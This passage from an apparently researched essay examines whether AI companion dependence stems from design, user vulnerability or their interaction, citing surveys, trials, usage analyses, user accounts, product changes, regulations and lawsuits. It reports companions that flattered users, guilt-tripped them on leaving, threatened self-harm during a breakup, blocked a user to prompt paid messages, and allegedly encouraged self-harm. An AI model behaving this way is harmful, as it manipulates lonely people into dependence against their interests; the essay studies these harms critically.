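| Maoxiang | 114 | 0.173 | 0.039 to 0.307 |
| Replika | 96 | 0.104 | −0.066 to 0.274 |
| Zhumengdao | 134 | 0.102 | −0.036 to 0.240 |
| Xingye | 144 | −0.048 | −0.178 to 0.082 |
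| Character.AI | 95 | −0.085 | −0.265 to 0.096 |
| Other products | 83 | 0.373 | 0.192 to 0.553 |

Much of the overall result comes from the 83 people who used other products. Without them, the interaction is no longer statistically significant, although the interval still includes the original estimate of 0.086. The paper's title states that loneliness amplifies the risk, but its conclusion, that the finding depends on the platform and needs replication, is better supported.

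If loneliness really matters more on Maoxiang than on Character.AI, that would be more relevant to the interaction explanation than the overall figure, because products would differ in how they affect lonely people. However, a rough test of the five named platforms gives a p-value of about 0.08, so their differences could be due to chance. Lonely people who choose Maoxiang may also differ from those who choose Character.AI.

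### Why perceived human-likeness is not a design feature

Perceived human-likeness had the strongest link with dependence in the survey (0.385). Liu and colleagues caution that they measured a perception, "not an objective design manipulation", so the result doesn't show that human-like design makes people dependent. Two people can use the same character and disagree about whether it truly cares about them, because their answers depend on what they hope for and how long they have used it, as well as on the software.

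A company can choose whether its companion has a face, remembers birthdays or claims to have feelings, but it can't directly set how human the companion seems to a particular user. Researchers studying design therefore need to vary those features or measure them in the product. The questionnaire's wording also inflates the link between perceived human-likeness and dependence, since the human-likeness scale covers whether the companion understands the user's subtle meanings and emotions, and the dependence scale covers whether it "really understands" the user.

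The interaction that Liu and colleagues tested has the same limitation. Loneliness and need satisfaction are both self-reported. Need satisfaction depends partly on the product, but the survey can't separate the product's effect from other influences.

### Why interactions need such large samples

The survey's figures also illustrate why researchers often miss interactions. Liu and colleagues report how much each factor added to the prediction of dependence, measured by f², as 0.163 for perceived human-likeness, 0.103 for need satisfaction and only 0.012 for the interaction. By a standard calculation, a study would need roughly 50, 75 and 650 people, respectively, to have an 80% chance of detecting effects of those sizes. If the true interaction is the 0.057 from the named platforms, a study would need about 1,500.

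Experiments have the same difficulty. To test whether a warm chatbot affects lonely people more than others, researchers must compare two estimates, each based on only part of the sample.

If warmth raises dependence scores by 0.2 standard deviations on average, a trial needs about 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Now suppose half the participants are lonely, and warmth raises their scores by 0.3 standard deviations and the other participants' scores by 0.1. The effect is three times as large in lonely people, but a trial needs about 3,100 participants for the same chance of detecting the difference. If the effects are 0.25 and 0.15, it needs about 12,500. If only a fifth of participants are lonely, the 3,100 rises to about 4,900, so researchers should recruit more lonely people than a random sample would contain.

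Most chatbot experiments are much smaller than this. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested warmth and personalisation on 407 people, enough to reliably detect an interaction between the two only if its coefficient was at least 0.24. The interaction in the Chinese survey was about a third of that, though the two studies' scales may not be strictly comparable.

### Trials that come close

Ibrahim and colleagues ran one of the trials that come closest to testing whether model and user tendencies reinforce each other. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The neutral version adds a comparison missing from the work of Cheng and colleagues, who had compared flattery only with criticism.

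People who used the sycophantic chatbot were 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring AI over friends and family for advice than people who used the neutral one. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. The researchers had planned in advance to test whether the effects on their main outcomes depended on the strength of people's social networks, their agreeableness or their earlier trust in AI advice. None of these made a significant difference.

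This counts against the idea that sycophancy affects only isolated people. It is weaker evidence that isolation makes no difference, because each version had only about 340 participants. If the effect on preference for AI had been three times as large in the half of participants with weaker social networks, the trial would have had roughly a one in four chance of detecting this by comparing the two halves. Using the full range of network scores would improve the odds only somewhat. The outcomes also don't establish dependence, since someone who asks a chatbot for advice almost as readily as they would ask a friend may still be able to stop.

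*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* provides a clearer example of a user's trait moderating the effect of AI support, although the trait was a preference and not a vulnerability. In two of its experiments, 944 people first chose whether to share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. The AI's advantage over human support depended on that first choice. Preferences also shifted towards AI, regardless of the first choice. This shift could be one step in a loop in which use increases the desire for more use, even if the chatbot never changes.

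*The Decision to Verify* (2026) also combined random assignment with user characteristics, but it studied whether people relied on a chatbot when searching for information. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one. A trial with such a small difference in warmth may be comparing two fairly warm chatbots, which makes any interaction between warmth and user characteristics harder to detect.

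Kirk and colleagues may already have data for a better test, since they measured loneliness and mental health before the trial began. However, in their main analyses they don't test whether warmth affected vulnerable people more. They report that people who were sadder about losing the chatbot were more likely to want AI companionship in future, and that this link was stronger with warmer chatbots. They describe this as consistent with a self-reinforcing cycle, but the sadness arose during the trial, so it doesn't measure how vulnerable people were beforehand.

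### The missing experiment

No single one of these trials randomly varies a companion's behaviour, measures users' vulnerability beforehand and then tracks problematic dependence. A trial that did all three could again recruit people about to download a companion app, but ensure that half of them had nobody to confide in. The researchers would measure participants' loneliness and attachment anxiety, then randomly give each person either an ordinary friendly companion or the same companion with one added feature, such as telling users that it misses them.

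After a year, the researchers would count the people who had tried and failed to cut down, or whose sleep, work or friendships had suffered. They could also switch the service off for a few days to see who became distressed. The interaction explanation would gain support if the feature raised the risk by many more percentage points among people without a confidant than among people with one.

In the invented example of a companion that says it misses its user, the risk ranged from 1% with neither factor to 12% with both. With those risks, the trial would need about 1,600 people, 400 in each of the four groups, for an 80% chance of detecting that the combined risk exceeds the sum of the separate effects. If all the risks were a quarter as high, it would need about 6,800 people in total. Either trial would need more people to allow for dropout.

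Testing for a feedback loop would require a further comparison, between two groups of users. In the first group, the companion could become warmer or cooler in response to what each user wrote. Each person in the second group would be paired with someone in the first and get the same sequence of changes, regardless of what they wrote. Both groups would then receive the same amount of warmth, but only the first group's companion would adjust its warmth to the user. Researchers would also have to keep the conversations, because a model trained on user ratings may treat susceptible people differently even when everyone has the same version.

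A company whose product already has a feature that researchers expect to harm lonely people could remove it for a randomly chosen half of its users. Nobody would face a greater risk than before, whereas giving the feature to lonely people would be hard to justify. Companies already run live comparisons of this kind, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 update. For this test, they would first need to ask users how lonely they are and whether they have people to confide in, then follow them for months to see who struggled to stop using the product.

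## Conversation records and users' own accounts

Developers hold much of the data needed to study feedback loops, because their servers record both users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Users also describe their relationships with chatbots in interviews and on forums. These sources can show whether the user or the chatbot first moved towards closeness, and how the other responded, in relationships that formed outside a study.

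### Scanning conversations that nobody reads

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations and kept only the classifiers' results. Each classifier was a prompt that asked a language model one question. Five broad classifiers checked for loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem problems, problematic use and possible dependence. If one of these came back positive, narrower classifiers checked for details, such as whether the user expressed affection or the chatbot used a pet name like "sweetie".

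The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with a group of heavy users, who on at least one day had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages. Heavy users showed more emotional signs of every kind, but most still showed very few. Among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English, most triggered a typical classifier for these signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations.

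The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for loneliness and the top tenth for affection may be different people. The concentration of the problem in a few users could come from those users' own troubles, but it would also appear if the chatbot behaved differently with them, as it did with a few users in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

Phang and colleagues followed the heavy users over three months. Among those with at least 14 days of use, emotional signs mostly stayed level or became less common, and increased only in a small group. This counts against a loop that draws most heavy users in deeper. However, people entered the heavy-user group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, so some would probably have calmed down anyway. For the small group whose signs increased, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model's behaviour or something in the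 users' lives was the cause.

The researchers also received 4,076 responses to a short survey. Heavy users were slightly more likely than randomly sampled users to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, though only a minority of either group considered it a friend. The survey missed many voice mode users because it appeared on the ChatGPT website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

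Researchers also ran the classifiers on conversations from the accompanying trial by Fang and colleagues, which assigned voices at random. The engaging voice produced more emotional cues than the neutral voice, but the people who heard it did not produce more in return. People who were lonelier at the start of the trial did produce more. This result is the most useful one for the interaction explanation, because it is evidence against a simple exchange in which a chatbot's warmth draws out the user's, at least for a difference in manner this modest.

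### How many people is 0.15%?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment. The company looked for patterns such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is close to problematic dependence.

Platformer calculated that this meant 1.2 million people, as ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. At the same rate, 1.8 million of them would show these signs in a given week. But the rate dates from October 2025, and both the models and their users have changed since. The number over a whole year would be higher, unless the same people show the signs every week.

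OpenAI also estimated that 0.03% of messages indicate heightened attachment. Based on the two figures, even these users probably write mostly about other things. If they send as many messages as the average user, about one in five of their messages shows attachment, and the share is smaller if they send more.

OpenAI warns that when something is this rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the result, and that its system has to tolerate some false alarms. For example, if 1,000 in every million users are attached, and the system finds 700 of them but wrongly flags 800 other people, the reported rate will be 0.15%, even though most of the people flagged are not attached. The reported rate will also be 0.15% if 4,000 in every million are attached and the system finds 1,500 of them with no false alarms. The true rate could therefore be well below or well above the published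 one.

The system can also detect only what people write. Owen panics when the service is down, and he can't send a message then. Dana's deletions would appear in a company's records as gaps in use. Someone who spends every night in a romantic role-play may never mention the job they are neglecting.

### Figures for Claude

Anthropic has published comparable figures for its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations to see how often an AI might disempower people by leading them to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They also measured several conditions that might make this more likely, including attachment and dependency. According to Anthropic, severe attachment, such as treating Claude as a romantic partner, appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations. Severe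 dependency, where someone seemed unable to get through the day without Claude, appeared in about 1 in 2,500.

These rates are equivalent to 0.08% and 0.04%, but they don't show that Claude's users are less attached than ChatGPT's, because Anthropic counted conversations, whereas OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of users. A person who shows attachment in one of 50 conversations in a week would count as one attached user in OpenAI's figure, but as one attached conversation out of 50 in Anthropic's.

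Purely practical requests lower Anthropic's rates, as they do OpenAI's figure. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of 1 million sampled conversations. If all the severe attachment occurred in conversations like these, about 1 in 70 of them would show it.

Anthropic's data on user ratings are more directly relevant to the causes of dependence. People gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, but less often than usual when they seemed to have acted on the chatbot's value judgments or sent messages it had drafted. Some wrote that they should have listened to their intuition. Williams and colleagues had used simulated users to show that training on approval can reward harmful replies, and these ratings suggest that real users also approve of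 replies they later regret. However, people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. Few people rate conversations, and those who do may not be typical.

Anthropic concludes that users play an active part rather than being passively manipulated. In its account, people ask Claude to decide for them and Claude obliges instead of redirecting them, which creates a feedback loop. As Claude's developer, Anthropic has an interest in stressing the user's part, though its account doesn't excuse the model. The evidence for a loop is also limited, because Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations. They can show that someone asked for a script and received one, but not that receiving it made the person more likely to ask again the next week.

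### Companions that ask to be needed

Companies' records don't show what a relationship with a chatbot meant to the user. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues studied this in *Too human and not human enough* (2024), which analyzes mental health harms from emotional dependence on Replika. They used grounded theory, in which researchers build categories from people's accounts instead of starting with a hypothesis.

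*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* covers a wider range of products. Its researchers interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. In several cases, the companion seems to have made the first romantic move. One woman's chatbot ended an essay it had written for her by thanking "my human partner". When she asked what it meant, it asked whether she would be willing, and she agreed. A man said his companion flirted with him before they had a romantic relationship. The design explanation predicts openings like these, but the accounts don't show what the users had written in the weeks before.

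Once a relationship had begun, some companions turned the conversation to their own supposed needs. One student told his companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. He immediately asked what was worrying it and ended up comforting the software.

The most alarming case involved a Character.AI companion that threatened to kill itself when a woman wanted to break up. Another user had created the companion and based it on a character in a novel who has a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the model playing that role rather than from an attempt by the company to keep a customer. The link to money was clearer in another case, where a woman's companion would get angry and block her, and she had to pay for more messages because she used up her free ones winning it back. That still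 doesn't prove that the company planned the quarrels. The researchers conclude that such companions are "designed to hold onto their users", but interviews with users can show only how the products behave, not why they behave that way.

Six of the 16 relationships had ended. One man's situation was closer to Dana's. He wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid but couldn't stick to his decision, and he attributed this to how lifelike its animated characters were.

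### Three kinds of self-described addiction

Some people who call themselves addicted to chatbots are not attached to a companion. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen and colleagues classified 125 of 334 Reddit entries as escapist role-play, in which people become absorbed in fictional worlds. Another 86 described a pseudosocial companion, a chatbot the user treats as a real friend or partner. Thirteen described an "epistemic rabbit hole", an endless search for answers that has little to do with companionship. The remaining entries didn't clearly fit any type.

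Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts, 32% described conflict with other parts of life, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down. One person wrote of repeatedly deleting and reinstalling the app, feeling stressed, and finding relief only in more chatting. This is very close to Dana's pattern. But the percentages partly reflect how the researchers found these entries, by searching Reddit for words like "addiction" and "hooked".

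The post counts in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) also largely reflect the choice of forums. Zhu, Coifman and Jin took their posts from one forum for chatbot addiction and another for the dangers of AI in general. They found 176 posts mainly about addiction and dependency and 153 about relapse, recovery and support.

Accounts of quitting offer some evidence about causes. Just trying to break the habit helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Among people absorbed in role-play, substitutes such as writing stories, drawing or gaming had helped in 18 of 19 entries. Making real connections had helped all four people with a pseudosocial companion who reported trying it, but none of the three who were absorbed in role-play. If different replacements work for different people, the chatbots were probably meeting different needs, as Kardefelt-Winther's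 theory of compensatory use would suggest. But the result for real connections rests on only seven people. A split that clean would occur by chance about once in 35 times, and the researchers compared several strategies, which makes a chance finding more likely. People who had recently quit may also have relapsed after posting.

### Overreliance in donated chats

Donated conversations avoid some of these problems because they show what people and companions wrote. *From Reliance to Overreliance* introduces a taxonomy that separates 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance from 35 kinds of harm. The researchers applied this taxonomy to 114 conversation histories from Character.AI and Replika, after removing those that were purely role-play. They found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of the histories and at least one harm in 10.5%.

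The first figure sounds worse than it is, because the most common behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its experiences, followed by sharing details of one's private life. Ruth does both. The researchers coded emotional dependence in only 16 of the 114 histories, and a compulsive return to the chatbot in only one. As in the ChatGPT study, a few people accounted for much of the behaviour, with five histories containing 61% of the messages that showed any of it.

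But compulsive return is also hard to see in these records. Only 63 of the 130 people in the wider dataset had usable dates on their messages, and half of those histories covered about two and a half hours or less, which is too short to show someone coming back night after night.

Separating behaviour from harm is useful, but the categories overlap. The researchers counted emotional dependence as a behaviour and "dependency" as a harm, then found that the two often occurred together. Some of the harms also had little to do with the chatbot's conduct. After her companion suggested seeing a therapist, one woman wrote that she was starting to hate herself and couldn't afford one. The suggestion was reasonable and may have reminded her of a problem she already had.

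Another woman treated a companion called Alaric as a romantic partner and credited it with helping to keep her alive. But she also felt guilty for not spending more time with it, and complained that it no longer sent her the poems and flowers it once had. Because she missed these earlier attentions, even a decrease in Alaric's affection could cause her distress.

### One relationship from start to finish

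*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* includes the account with the most complete sequence of events, from a woman whose relationship with a Replika companion lasted between one and three months. She came to it worried about an exam and afraid of ending up alone.

One user at first saw the companion as a tool. It answered everything she wrote with another question, and as she told it more, its replies became more personal. She found this endearing and began to think about the companion and care about it. One day she asked whether she would get to college still single and die alone with her cats. The companion told her she would meet plenty of people and added, "and you have me". She decided this was true, and from then on the companion seemed more like a person to her.

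Later she told the companion that she would like to go out and talk to people instead. It agreed that this might be good for her, but added that until then she always had it. After her exam she felt she no longer needed its support and decided to delete the app. Its farewell made her doubt the decision, but the relationship ended. When she logged in again several years later to look at the old chats for the study, the companion told her it had missed her.

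In this account, her disclosures made the companion's replies more personal, and those replies made her more attached. The crucial line, "you have me," seems to have affected her because she was already afraid of being alone. Someone without that fear might have read it as a pleasantry. If the companion had stopped after telling her that she would meet people, she might have gone on seeing it as a tool. The interaction explanation proposes this kind of mechanism.

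The ending fits the vulnerability explanation better, since she left when the exam was over and she no longer needed support. She hesitated but managed to leave, so nothing she described amounts to problematic dependence. She was recalling events from years earlier and didn't share her chats with the researchers, so she may have remembered the sequence as neater than it was.

### The missing comparison group

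A sequence like hers shows how a companion's reply might deepen an attachment, but not whether such replies make dependence more likely. To find that out, researchers would need to know how often people who never became dependent received the same replies.

Regular users probably received manipulative replies often. In De Freitas and colleagues' study of farewells, 37% of replies across five companion apps were manipulative. If each goodbye carried that risk independently, someone who said goodbye ten times would have a 99% chance of getting at least one such reply. Nearly every regular user of these apps, including users like Ruth, could then describe a clingy companion. Contented users have little reason to do so on a forum about addiction, so readers there mostly see accounts from dependent users and may naturally blame the clinginess for the dependence.

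Interview studies select people in a similar way. The 16 young adults had all been in a romantic relationship with an AI, and some had already posted about it publicly. A team at Carnegie Mellon University is studying court documents because researchers have so little access to private conversations (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). Court cases can provide long, detailed histories, but they come from people who allege serious harm, and each side chooses what to emphasise.

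A developer could make the missing comparison. Phang and colleagues had already linked survey answers to conversation records for around 400 people. In a larger study, the developer could regularly ask users whether they had tried and failed to cut down, then compare the earlier conversations of those who had with those of users who had not but had been just as lonely and used the chatbot just as much. If the chatbot had told the first group more often that it missed them, without being asked to and before their problems began, that would be much stronger evidence against the design than any number of accounts from dependent users alone.

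## What product changes, restrictions and lawsuits show

When a company changes a companion that people depend on, the change is a rough test of whether dependence falls, as the design explanation predicts, or people move to another app or habit. But companies usually change a product for everyone at once, which leaves no unchanged group for comparison, and researchers mostly have to rely on what people post afterwards.

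### Replika in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025

In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play from its companions after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Adults outside Italy lost the feature too, and some felt romantically rejected. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic.

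De Freitas and his colleagues treated both changes as natural experiments, events that alter one thing for many people without a researcher arranging it. Boles reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) that they classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among posts expressing attachment-related loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

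These are shares of posts, not of people. If 13 of every 100 posts were negative before the Replika change, 40 more complaints would raise the share to 38%, and a small group of regular posters could have written them.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the #keep4o protest over GPT-4o on X. The posts covered nine days in August 2025 and came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed a bond with the model, and 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business that relied on it. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

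OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, the most common was trust or a continuing relationship (37%), followed by its style of conversation (31%), users' rights (29%) and the lack of an equivalent alternative (28%). Most posts gave no reason, so the posts citing trust or a relationship make up only about 15% of all those that the language model could interpret.

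### Why grief does not identify a cause

Distress at losing a chatbot is a sign of attachment, but it doesn't show how the attachment formed. It could have come from a companion that kept telling people it needed them, or from years of loneliness that any patient listener would have eased.

Many Replika users were already strongly attached to their companions. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. Scientific American describes users' grief when another companion app, Soulmate, shut down. The mourners knew that they had not been talking to a person, and many were already bereaved or isolated. Their bereavement and isolation are consistent with the vulnerability explanation, but people who grieve enough to talk to a researcher or a journalist may not be typical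 users.

Some of the anger also came from the way companies made these changes. Lai found that posts describing a loss of choice in stronger terms were more likely to present the protest as a matter of rights. People resent losing an option even when they aren't attached to it, and some paying customers would also have complained if a company had suddenly removed a spreadsheet program they liked.

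Comparing the two products does not show whether design or user vulnerability explains the larger reaction on the Replika forum. The company built Replika for intimacy, but people who want intimacy are also more likely to choose it. The changes also differed, as Replika removed a sexual feature without warning, whereas OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance. De Freitas told Boles that he doesn't know how much of the effect comes from individual differences, such as having fewer offline friends, but suspects that they combine with the apps' design.

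Comparing different users of the same product is more informative. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found that 78.4% of Japanese posts about the August removal described the loss in terms of attachment, compared with 38.2% of English posts. Both groups lost the same model at the same time, so the gap probably reflects, at least partly, differences in the users, their culture or how they write about loss, unless GPT-4o behaved very differently in Japanese.

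Many protesters complained that OpenAI's newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim by sending identical scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotional scenarios, including a romantic advance and a teenager looking for an AI friend. An automated judge gave all three models almost the same average empathy score, between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o at detecting a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but somewhat lower at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

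The protesters may still have noticed a real difference. Keeman and Keeman instructed every model to be warm, and the newest one they tested was a small version of GPT-5. The scores were also so close to the maximum that the judge had little room to distinguish between models. Even if empathy did stay the same, people may have missed something that scripted conversations can't measure, such as a familiar turn of phrase or the sense of a shared past.

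### Where people went

If dependence comes mainly from users' needs, people who lose a companion should look for another, and some did. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on interviews, a survey and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, found that people responded to disruptive updates by giving their companions new instructions or moving them to other platforms. Lai describes Jaime Banks's study of the Soulmate shutdown, in which some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service. Others, who saw the companion as inseparable from the app, grieved as if it had died.

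Rebuilding the same character on another product, with the same name and pet phrases, is weaker evidence for the vulnerability explanation than it first seems, because the first product may have created the attachment. A better test would compare equally lonely users of clingy and plain companions to see which group searched harder for a replacement.

The posts also don't show whether people became less dependent once GPT-4o was gone, which is the result that matters most for the design explanation. Someone who missed it for a week and then started phoning her sister again would have had no reason to post about it under #keep4o.

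### Better replies, unknown effects on users

OpenAI has published more figures on emotional reliance than most companies. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had retrained ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. If someone now says they would rather talk to an AI than to people, the model should thank them, add that it can't replace other people, and ask what makes talking to it easier. The company measured the improvement in three ways:

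| Test of replies about emotional reliance | Compared with | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 in August 2025 | About 80% |
| Experts' ratings of difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% |
| Automated ratings of difficult conversations | GPT-5 in August 2025 | 94% (from 50% of replies to 3%) |

The figures differ partly because the tests used different conversations and earlier models. The experts, who rated replies on several mental health topics, also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. In the automated tests, a language model checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* reports the same kind of results for newer voice models, whose score for emotional reliance rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on artificial prompts.

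All of these tests measure what the model writes. Owen could receive a perfect reply that suggested calling his brother and still panic the next time the service went down. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment comes closer to measuring how users are doing, but the company gave it for only one period. If it had published the rate before and after the retraining, using the same detection method, outsiders could have seen whether attachment fell along with the undesired replies. Even then, a drop might partly reflect users who had learned not to mention their feelings to a chatbot that gently lectured them.

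There is less evidence on break reminders. OpenAI reports no separate effect of ChatGPT's reminders on how long people stay or how they feel. Reminders appear only in long sessions, so Owen, with his ten minutes a week, would never see one. Dana might, but she already knows she should stop. A company could easily test reminders by showing them to a randomly chosen half of its long-session users and asking both halves some months later whether they had tried and failed to cut down.

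### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI went further in October 2025, when it announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. Keeman and Keeman note that this followed lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. There seem to be no published measurements of how the ban affected teenagers. A fall in the time they spent on the site would show only that the ban had kept them off it, since they might have gone to another app or back to their friends.

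An age limit does allow a useful comparison, however, because people just under eighteen are nearly the same as people just over it, except that only the older group can use the product. Researchers could survey existing users on both sides of the age limit and compare their loneliness and problematic use. Teenagers who lied about their age would make any difference look smaller than it was.

Character.ai filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection in October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. On 2 December it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, brand and AI models, with an offer worth over $32 million. It said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the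 platform would keep operating. The sale still faces a court hearing this month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

In *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general have tried to block the sale because it would transfer private conversations. They claim the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

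Knox and colleagues list this exposure to a company's fortunes as a separate, potentially harmful trait of companions, which they call vulnerability to product sunsetting. If a new owner closed the platform, a large number of users would lose their companions on the same day. Researchers who had surveyed users beforehand could learn far more than they did from the Replika and GPT-4o cases, where most of the evidence comes from people who were already upset.

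### What the rules assume about causes

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, regulate how the services are designed. TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* quotes a clause under which AI tools may no longer "excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction" or damage people's real relationships. The rules also restrict romantic relationships between AI and children, and require safety evaluations of companion chatbots. To enforce the ban on inducing emotional dependence, officials will have to decide whether a product induced it or merely attracted people who were prone to it.

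New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires a reminder, at least every three hours of continuous use, that the companion isn't human. California requires a similar reminder, along with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors. In September 2025, OpenAI began switching some sensitive or emotional ChatGPT conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen.

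| Kind of rule | Example | Explanation it fits best | People it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on design | China's ban on inducing dependence | Design | Those who would come to depend on even a plain chatbot |
| Limit by age or vulnerability | Character.AI's bar on under-18s | Vulnerability | Isolated adults |
| Duty triggered by the conversation | Suicide procedures in New York and California | Interaction | Those who never write about their problem |
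| Reminder after a set time | New York's three-hour notice | None in particular | Those who use a chatbot briefly but can't do without it |

Lawmakers needn't accept an explanation to adopt a rule that fits it, since a product's design is easier to change than its users' loneliness.

In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue for judging the situation instead of the user. They object that lists of vulnerable groups are never complete and that vulnerability changes. Someone who is doing well may become vulnerable after a divorce or a lost job. They propose that a chatbot take extra care when it detects signs such as growing exclusivity or distress when it is unavailable, and stop once the signs disappear. They make an exception for children. A companion may shape what a child expects of relationships without any sign of it in the conversation, so age may be the only warning.

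Their proposal also has drawbacks, because a chatbot has to monitor intimate conversations closely to notice such signs. It will sometimes misread them and may treat a user like Ruth as a patient because she said she had missed her companion while on holiday. Xu and colleagues present an ethical argument and have not tested whether the approach reduces dependence.

### The objection that restrictions hurt lonely people

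Xu and colleagues also object to restricting emotional conversation for everyone. Companions have supported isolated people, and in some documented cases have eased suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to. Removing a companion doesn't give its user human company, and users may move to models and role-play communities where nobody enforces safeguards.

How much dependence a ban prevents depends on where the barred users go. In the invented example of a companion that says it misses its user, 120 of 1,000 users with nobody to confide in became dependent with the feature and 40 without it. Barring all 1,000 from companions would prevent those 40 cases too, but it would also take a companion from 960 people who would not have become dependent on the redesigned one. If a third of the 1,000 then moved to an unregulated app that still had the feature, about 40 of them would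 become dependent there, and the ban would have prevented no more cases than the redesign.

A sudden restriction can also cause the distress that it aims to prevent. Replika's 2023 change was prompted by concern for minors, but it hurt adults. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) predicts that protective rules will end more of these relationships, and reports that no platform has yet designed a deliberate way to end them. This supports making changes gradually and with advance notice, as doctors taper a drug to ease withdrawal, more than it supports leaving a harmful feature in place.

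### How the lawsuits argue about causes

The best-known case against Character.AI concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, alleging that his death resulted from long and intimate conversations with the platform's chatbots. A federal judge let most of her claims go ahead in May 2025, but the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her suit and others like it, so no jury heard the evidence on causation. The settlement doesn't show that the chatbots caused his death, because defendants may settle for other reasons, such as the cost and publicity of a trial.

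Kentucky's attorney general is also suing Character.AI. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a newly unredacted complaint that accuses the company's chatbots of encouraging users in 2025 to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour, and the company has since added safety measures. Chatbot behaviour is often hard to verify afterwards, because the version the user talked to may no longer exist by the time a case comes to court.

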